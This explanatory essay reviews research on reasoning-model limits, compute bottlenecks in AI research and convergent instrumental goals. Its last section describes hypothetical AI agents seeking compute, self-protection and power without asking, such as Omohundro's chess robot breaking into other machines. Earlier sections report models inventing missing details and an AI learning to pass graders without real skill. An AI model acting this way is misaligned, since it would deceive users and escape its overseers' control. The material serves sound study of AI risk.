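*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), by Sprague and colleagues, found that chains of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems such as logic. Newer tests measure how quickly the gains run out on problems of different difficulty.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Raising the model's output limit from 256 tokens to 1,024 corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no right answers wrong. Raising it again to 4,096, this time on all 1,319 problems, corrected none and made one right answer wrong. Much of the first gain came from letting the model finish answers that the lower limit had cut off.

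*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K stayed flat as the thinking budget rose from 256 tokens, the smallest tested. This is probably because the limit applied only to the thinking, so the model could still write out an answer. Accuracy was equally flat on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, accuracy never settled, because some attempts kept reasoning without reaching a conclusion however large the budget.

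*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models and found a similar pattern. Scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 levelled off at moderate amounts of computation, while scores on the 2025 AIME levelled off only with more. Each point on these curves is a different model, so the curves also reflect differences in the models' abilities.

Competition math problems state everything the solver needs apart from general mathematics, so a reasoner with unlimited computation could solve all of them. If a model's accuracy levels off below 100% as it gets more time to think, the model has reached the limit of its method, as older chess engines did when extra time stopped helping.

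Some tasks mix reasoning with finding information. *TIME* (2025) tested models on questions about when things happened. Reasoning models were better than ordinary ones at logical questions about time, but not consistently better at locating a date or an event in a text. When a model had found the wrong passage, it sometimes repeated the same reasoning instead of correcting the mistake.

### Recalling facts

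Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested whether longer thinking helps models answer factual questions from memory. They ran 14 reasoning models on three sets of questions, without search or other tools:

- SimpleQA has short questions on many subjects, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010.
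- FACTS Parametric has questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as which hockey stadium in India is the highest.
- FRAMES has questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

Some models have a setting for how hard or how long they think. For the others, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

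For most of the models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. Accuracy for o4-mini hardly changed on any of the three sets, although the model used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest. GPT-5 gained 3–5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although it wrote more than twice as much. The clearest exceptions were two Gemini 2.5 models, which gained over six points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The 256-token budget had often stopped them before they finished, and a further increase to 2,048 tokens brought no additional gain.

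Longer thinking often produced more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by over 15 percentage points as its average reasoning grew from 300 tokens to 3,300. The share rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer after less thinking.

Errors can rise while accuracy stays the same, because a model that declines fewer questions may only be guessing more. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 100 questions, 30 correctly and 20 incorrectly. If it answers 80 after thinking longer but still gets only 30 right, its accuracy over all 100 questions remains 30%, while its errors rise from 20 to 50.

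In one case, gpt-oss-20b had to give the year in which the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of an AI society. The correct year was 1993. After a little thinking, the model answered that it didn't know. When it thought longer, its reasoning went from "maybe" 2005 to "fairly sure" and cited a membership list it could not consult.

In a few models, errors fell with longer thinking, but mostly because the models declined to answer more questions. Of the SimpleQA errors that Grok-3 mini avoided by thinking longer, it avoided 93% by answering "I don't know". Majority voting over 15 attempts per question had a similar effect. Every model tested made fewer errors than with one attempt, mainly by declining more often. Accuracy did not improve for o3-mini and rose four points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA.

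A little thinking was often much better than none. Zhao and colleagues tested five models with thinking off (or at its minimum, for the GPT-5 models) and with a small amount of thinking. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 47.1 |
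| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 17.0 |

GPT-5 doubled its score on SimpleQA with fewer than 500 tokens of thinking on average. Qwen3-8B gained nothing on SimpleQA but doubled its score on FRAMES, possibly because it lacks most of the obscure facts SimpleQA tests but has learned some of the more familiar ones that must be combined to answer FRAMES questions.

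### Why a fixed model cannot add information

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any amount of thinking can achieve. Let c be the question, A the right answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while working on the question, and Z its final answer. The right answer can affect T only through what training left in the model, and it can affect Z only through T. These form a chain, A → M → T → Z, so by the data-processing inequality,

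I(A; Z | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c).

The final answer therefore can't contain more information about the truth than the trained model already did. This limit applies to long chains of thought, repeated attempts and majority votes, even if the method also uses the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. It doesn't apply to methods that use a search engine or a checker with its own knowledge, because these add information from outside the model.

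A result known as Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are m equally likely answers, so that identifying the right one takes log₂ m bits, and the model holds I bits about it. After the final answer Z, at least log₂ m − I bits of uncertainty remain. But one bit is enough to say whether Z is right, and if it is wrong, at most another log₂ m bits identify the right answer. If P is the probability of an error, the remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + P log₂ m. Combining the two gives

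P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m.

If an obscure person's birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, log₂ m is about 8.5. By the formula, a model with no information about the date will be wrong at least 88% of the time. (This lower bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time.) If the model holds 3 bits per person on average, it will be wrong at least 53% of the time.

A model could have an average of 3 bits of information about each birthday in different ways. If it knows 35% of the birthdays exactly and nothing about the others, it will be wrong about 65% of the time. If it can narrow every birthday to about 46 equally likely days, it will be wrong about 98% of the time. Longer thinking can't lower either error rate.

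The birthday calculation assumes that each answer is an *arbitrary fact*, which nobody could infer from other facts or guess from a general pattern. Many facts aren't like this. A model that has never read when a certain bridge opened might work it out from the date of the first train to cross it. And if nearly all questions of some type have the same answer, a model can score well by always giving that answer.

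### The same model with and without search

Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit by giving GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a collection in which each question combines several obscure clues. One asks for the title of a 1980s animated film, given that an article about it was written by someone who shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

When the model could search a collection of documents, more test-time compute raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy did not change and its wrong answers rose by over ten percentage points.

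The test without search is good evidence that more thinking could not supply what the model was missing. The test with search is harder to interpret, because a model that works for longer can also run more searches and read more documents. Some of the 11.8-point gain may therefore have come from new information, although Zhao and colleagues treat the test as a case where computation was the limit. Giving the model a fixed set of documents and varying only how long it thinks about them would separate the effect of more thinking from the effect of new information.

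### Facts a model holds but cannot find

The theorem sets an upper limit, but it doesn't show that the models had reached it. A model may have learned a fact in training and still fail to produce it when asked.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure how often this happens. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article text just before the fact and had it supply the missing part. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked it four questions without the article, two of them in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, rather than where Oasis played theirs).

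The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, but only 11–12% with it. Among reasoning models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those it hadn't stored. Thinking helped most with facts from rarely read articles and with reversed questions.

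Thinking can help a language model recall a simple fact, such as where Oasis first played, even though there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons, one of which is that extra tokens give the model more steps of calculation, even when the text is useless. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and this alone raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 20.6% to 26.2%. The benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens of this filler, after which adding more made the results worse.

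The content of real reasoning helped more. Gekhman and colleagues took a short list of related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the list with thinking turned off. The model regained most of the benefit of thinking. Similarly, a person trying to remember someone's name may think of where they met. However, the model's chains of thought were more likely to end in a wrong answer when they contained false facts.

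Models may also think less effectively about facts than they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its recall by just over one point on two question sets. The same instruction did not help on mathematics, where reasoning models already get most of their training. Further training on factual questions also improved recall.

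A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the answer. Calderon and colleagues could distinguish facts a model lacked from facts it failed to recall because a different prompt brought out some that longer thinking had not. Their results may not apply to SimpleQA, since its questions are harder and the models may lack more of the answers. But for familiar facts, the strongest models fall short mainly because they can't recall what they have stored, and better methods could help without new data.

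### Noticing that something is missing

A model that lacks a fact should ideally say so, look the fact up or ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions with no definite answer. In one, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so the model should ask for the weight.

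Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining unanswerable questions. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the versions without it, even on mathematics and science questions. Often a model's reasoning mentioned that information was missing, but its final answer filled the gap with an invented detail. Larger token budgets raised accuracy on questions that had answers but generally made the models worse at declining those that didn't.

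The extra training might have changed the models in other ways too. *DeclineCraft* (2026) avoids this problem by testing 13 models with thinking on and off. When the models had no documents to read, thinking lowered by 14 points the rate at which they correctly declined to answer. They often switched from saying they didn't know to claiming that the question rested on a false assumption. When they had documents, thinking raised the rate by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount in the other seven models.

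Reasoning models also use a lot of computation on questions that no computation could settle. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens when a problem lacked a necessary fact as when it was complete. The models often identified the gap early but kept returning to the question and guessing what the user had meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even when they answer both. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models still wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

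Scoring rules may be part of the cause. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Zhao and colleagues recommend that researchers report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

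### Asking for the right fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models can identify which missing fact they need. Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model is asked how many she has now. The answer is the number she started with minus one, so the model should ask for the starting number. A problem is *underspecified* if the given facts allow more than one answer, and a set of unknowns is *sufficient* if learning their values would always determine the answer. In each test problem, one further fact was enough, and the model had to choose it from a list.

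OpenAI's o1-preview correctly chose which missing piece of information to obtain in 91% of school mathematics problems, but in only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems about stacking blocks. A simple program that searched the possibilities to a depth of ten steps got 99.8% of the logic problems and 94% of the planning problems right. The problems therefore contained enough information to determine what was missing, but o1-preview often failed to work it out. Choosing what to observe can thus itself be limited by computation.

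A model that could solve the complete problem did not always ask a good question when a fact was missing. When Li and colleagues counted only the problems that each model could solve with the missing fact restored, the best score on planning rose to 54%, but scores on logic hardly changed.

Many real problems lack more than one fact, as when a driver working out the fuel cost of a trip knows neither the distance nor the price of petrol. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to such problems and to newer models, including GPT-5. When a logic problem lacked two facts, the models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking before they had enough information, and telling them how many facts were missing helped only slightly. When the researchers supplied all the missing facts,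 the models solved the logic problems.

A model can answer correctly without gathering enough information. Huang and colleagues point to a medical test in which one model chose the right answer in 60–70% of cases before asking any questions. They therefore recorded separately whether each model had gathered enough information to determine the answer.

AI agents doing long tasks face the same choice between asking and guessing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with important details removed and let them ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

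*LHAW* (2026) measured how much asking questions helped models on programming tasks with missing details, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The chance to ask raised GPT-5.2's score by 22 points to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score without asking, 79%, but gained nothing from being able to ask.

Questions also take up the user's time, so the model that asks most isn't always the most useful. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of its attempts but gained more from each question than any other model. A user who minds interruptions might prefer it to a model that solves a few more tasks by asking more often.

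## AI research: whether thinking can replace experiments

A language model that lacks a fact can sometimes look it up or ask the user. A machine-learning researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works usually has to train a model with it and measure the result. These experiments run on computer chips, so when she asks for more computing power (often shortened to "compute"), she may want more experimental data rather than more time to think.

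A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need the training run, because the code, the data and the random numbers determine the result, much as the public key determined the device's answers in the attack on RSA. But real researchers, human or AI, can rarely predict a run's exact result with less computation than the run itself takes, so for them the run serves as an observation.

### Thinking and testing on the same chips

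An AI company can use its chips to run AI researchers, which propose ideas and write code, or to run the experiments these researchers design. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% to run their experiments. If each researcher needed a tenth as much compute to run, the company could run ten times as many on the same chips, but each would have a tenth as much compute for experiments.

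AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, but also for synthetic training data and unreleased models.

The share of research compute that goes to thinking is growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. They think such uses still account for a small part of research spending.

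### The elasticity of substitution

Suppose a company suddenly had a thousand times as much research labour but no more compute for experiments. How much faster would its methods improve? Economists often approach such questions with a production function that has a *constant elasticity of substitution*:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, Y is the effective research effort they produce together, and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^α L^(1−α).

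Let the weights be equal and let both inputs start at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and a thousandfold rise in labour gives

Y = 2 / (1 + 1/1,000) ≈ 2.

This is like a project that takes a week of thinking and a week of running experiments. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over a week. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5, and the same rise in labour gives

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266.

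The table shows how many times larger Y becomes when only labour increases.

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

Labour and compute are *complements* when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1 and *substitutes* when it is above 1. When they are complements, a fixed amount of compute sets a ceiling on output, however much labour is added.

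The result also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give compute a weight of about two thirds, based on a guess at its share of research spending. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold rise in labour alone multiplies output by only 10.

### Would a million AI researchers run out of experiments?

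Some researchers expect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Sceptics reply that the need to run experiments would slow these systems down. Epoch AI pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour could make progress only about six times faster.

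Tom Davidson argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that figures from factories are a poor guide to AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. A factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one.

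Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, working by itself, made several improvements that increased the output of the same hardware. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these keep getting larger. Davidson replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, at which extra researchers would have been useless without extra experiments. It is weaker against an elasticity of 0.7, because AI companies also hired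 many more researchers, who may have partly made up for the shortage of experiments.

Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, and that the difference between those values hardly matters in the early stages. This fits the table's figures for a tenfold rise in labour (2.8 against 3.2) but fits less well for a thousandfold rise (10 against 32). He bases his range partly on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that unlimited labour could speed progress up more than tenfold. He admits that a sceptic could reject that judgement.

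Some delays would remain even if labour could replace a lot of compute. Ho and Whitfill note that researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so a million AI researchers could not do a decade's work in five minutes.

### One dataset, two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company trying to minimise costs will use more compute per worker when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, the formula predicts that compute per worker will rise 100-fold when σ is 2, but only about threefold when σ is 0.5.

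Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per worker. In the simplest version of the model, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute.

The other version assumes that larger models require larger experiments. It replaces raw research compute with the number of experiments the compute could run at close to the size of the company's biggest models. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

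Neither number deserves much confidence. The dataset has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show the effect of changing it. The second version of the model also uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute.

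The first version's estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

Better statistics might not help much, because compute became cheaper, models grew and companies hired more people all at the same time. Companies may have used more compute per worker because it was cheap or because bigger models needed bigger experiments, and the records fit both explanations. Biologists face the same problem when two genes are always active together, and they solve it by switching one off.

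### Experiments on experimenters

The equivalent in AI research would be to deliberately vary the amount of labour or compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. If they usually do, small experiments can replace large ones. Only a few companies could run this test at the largest scale, because it requires as much compute as training a leading model.

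Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly vary both labour and compute across teams. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The table shows that only doubling the labour is a weak test. Output would rise by 33% if the elasticity were 0.5 and by 46% if it were 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. With ten times the labour, output would be either 1.8 or 4.3 times as high, a difference that would be much easier to detect. A company could run this larger test with ten times as many AI agents, though it could hardly hire ten times as many people for a trial.

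### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also ask a question that doesn't require knowing the elasticity. Would AI progress now speed up by itself, even if companies stopped adding people and chips? For this to happen, each improvement in AI has to raise research effort enough to produce a larger improvement next time. They express the condition as a product of three numbers:

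(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of AI capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research at 1. They estimate the third number at 6.5. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

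Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Staff at Anthropic reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain per point is probably lower.

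The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms overall improve tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began using coding agents heavily, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that progress is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI's effect on research to keep growing.

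It also does not settle whether experiments will become the bottleneck later. If they do, each further gain in AI capability will add less to research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model of the same process that leaves out experimental compute, and describes this omission as an important restriction.

### Research taste

If the number of experiments is fixed, researchers can still choose better ones. AI researchers use the term *research taste* for the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

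Suppose a team makes 16 changes to its training method and the new model is worse. Exactly one change caused the problem, and each is equally likely to be the cause. If the team undoes one change at a time, it will need about eight training runs on average to find the cause. If it undoes half the remaining candidates each time, it will need only four.

Four runs is also the minimum, because identifying one of 16 equally likely changes takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and a run that shows only whether the problem has gone away provides at most one. An engineer who studied the code and saw that only two changes could have caused the problem would need one run. Thinking can therefore replace experiments when what the team already knows contains part of the answer, and it can make the remaining experiments more informative.

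As evidence of how much taste matters, Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times faster. These are only guesses from a few people, but they suggest that current researchers are far from getting the most out of their experiments.

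AI models may be improving at some of these choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Managing a whole project is harder than making a single good decision, though, because the researcher must also notice when an earlier decision was wrong.

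### What AI agents do with a research budget

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

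The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was how the agents chose and interpreted experiments. They tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. One grader called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

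It is a mistake for an agent to drop an idea after one negative result from a small test, because the idea can still have a good chance of working. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the test is so small that it would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance that the idea is right only to 42%. If the test would detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result lowers that chance to about 10%.

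Both agents could have run more experiments, and both finished with over half of their reasoning budget unused. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than designing better tests. Like the models in QuestBench that could solve a problem but not identify the missing fact, the agents had trouble deciding what to observe.

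Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a more realistic dataset but spent most of its reasoning budget trying different ideas. It began testing a promising one at a larger scale only when little money was left. Its paper had many of the same faults.

Extra reasoning helped somewhat. In earlier trials with reasoning turned off, the agents read less of the existing research and wrote worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time alone would have fixed the main faults, but they didn't test this.

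The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclose having publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. The results are good evidence that the agents tested lacked research taste, but they don't show how long this will remain true.

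### Skills that need data from outside

The experiments discussed so far all run on a company's own chips. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that such experiments are enough to improve software but not to learn most other work. A model can practise programming on its own because it can run the code and check the result, but it can't check a negotiating strategy or a military drone design that way.

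The internet contains plenty of advice on how to negotiate, but few complete records of negotiations and their outcomes. Reed compares training on such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples, nor do simulations if their designers don't know how customers or opponents will react.

Even in software, automatic checks can mislead. Reed cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real programs. An AI that improved itself against such a test might learn to pass it without becoming equally good at the job. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think AI progress is more likely to speed up first in easily checked tasks than across the whole economy.

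The strongest reply to Reed is that an AI could learn how to learn. People often master a new job within months, and an AI that learned even faster would need little practice after deployment. Reed answers that a company could not tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on varied real problems. That seems too strong, since a method that did well on hundreds of unfamiliar games and simulated jobs would probably do well on some real jobs. Reed also admits that his claim about the data that companies have is partly a guess.

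Companies can also collect the missing data by selling their models. When a customer has a model attempt a real task and reports whether it succeeded, the company gets an observation that more training runs could not replace.

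## Whether capable agents would seek compute, sensors or laboratories

AI companies buy chips to do more calculation, and they collect customers' results to learn things they can't calculate. An AI agent with its own goals might seek both for the same reasons. Some researchers think it would seek them for almost any goal, and fear that it would take them without asking.

### The same means for different goals

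*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. These include improving themselves, protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The paper opens with a robot that has the harmless-sounding goal of playing chess. Extra computing power would help it win, so without precautions it might try to break into other machines.

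The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea of convergent goals in 2012. A goal is convergent if achieving it would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, a machine that calculates digits of pi and one that looks for malaria drugs could both benefit from faster chips. Bostrom's list also includes an agent's survival, keeping its goals unchanged, better technology and *cognitive enhancement*, which covers any improvement in reasoning. He expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons.

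Bostrom argues that whether an agent would want to be smarter depends on its goals and situation. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for intelligence of its own, and if thinking and knowledge take time, effort or storage, it may prefer less of both. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. He expects an agent to want cognitive enhancement very strongly in one special case, when it has nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Enhancement might then give it enough of an advantage to shape the whole future.

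### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses *decision trees* to make the vague phrase "a wide range of goals" precise. In a tree, the agent chooses at some points, chance decides with fixed probabilities at others, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, which determines the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a *lottery*. By his definition, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

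Suppose an agent must set a dial to A or B, and a hidden switch is equally likely to be at A or B. A lamp lights if the dial matches the switch and stays dark otherwise. Whatever the agent does, there is a 10% chance that a fuse blows first. If the agent can't see the switch, every choice gives the same odds of 45% lit, 45% dark and 10% blown fuse. If it can see the switch, it can choose any chance of lighting the lamp from 0% to 90%.

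Tarsney assumes that nobody knows what the agent wants, so he draws its utilities at random. He rules out favouritism between outcomes, allows every pattern of utilities some chance, and gives zero probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally. His Proposition 1 proves that if one option offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger option. The agent can't do worse with the larger option, because it includes every lottery in the smaller one, and for some goals one of the extra lotteries is better than all the rest.

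In the lamp example, an agent that wants light and one that wants darkness will both look at the switch. An agent that cares only about the fuse has no reason to look and may or may not look, so Proposition 1 establishes only a tendency.

Proposition 2 gives certainty under the stricter condition that the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. If a control panel lets an agent see the switch and also set the chance of a blown fuse anywhere from 5% to 15%, every agent that prefers some outcome to another will want the panel.

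These results cover free information because an agent can ignore what it observes, as in the proof of Good's theorem. Tarsney also mentions money, energy and compute as all-purpose resources that might expand an agent's options whatever its goals. He admits that treating them this way requires more idealisation, since few resources help with every goal.

The propositions also imply that some agents would accept risks to gain power. If the agent values a lit lamp at 1 and everything else at 0, looking raises its expected utility from 0.45 to 0.9. It would therefore try to look as long as the risk of causing permanent darkness was below 50%.

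### Options that can't be ranked

In real decisions, one option rarely includes everything that another offers. An agent that buys a telescope has less money for chips, so each purchase opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof uses a choice like the following, in which an agent faces four possible outcomes and can take either a shield or a booster. The shield lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of one third. The booster lets it raise the probability of one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others with one sixth.

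An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It expects 1 with the shield and 5/6 with the booster, so it prefers the shield. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and three at 0. It expects 1/3 with the shield and 1/2 with the booster, so it prefers the booster. We can't say which device a random agent will probably pick until we know which sort of agent is more common.

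Proposition 1 may often predict that an agent would accept free chips or free sensors, but it doesn't predict which one the agent would buy.

### Gallow's objection

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) argues that Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent would rationally pursue something from the fact that it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the probability of failure. Similarly, an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind first, since this would delay the delivery.

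Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires.

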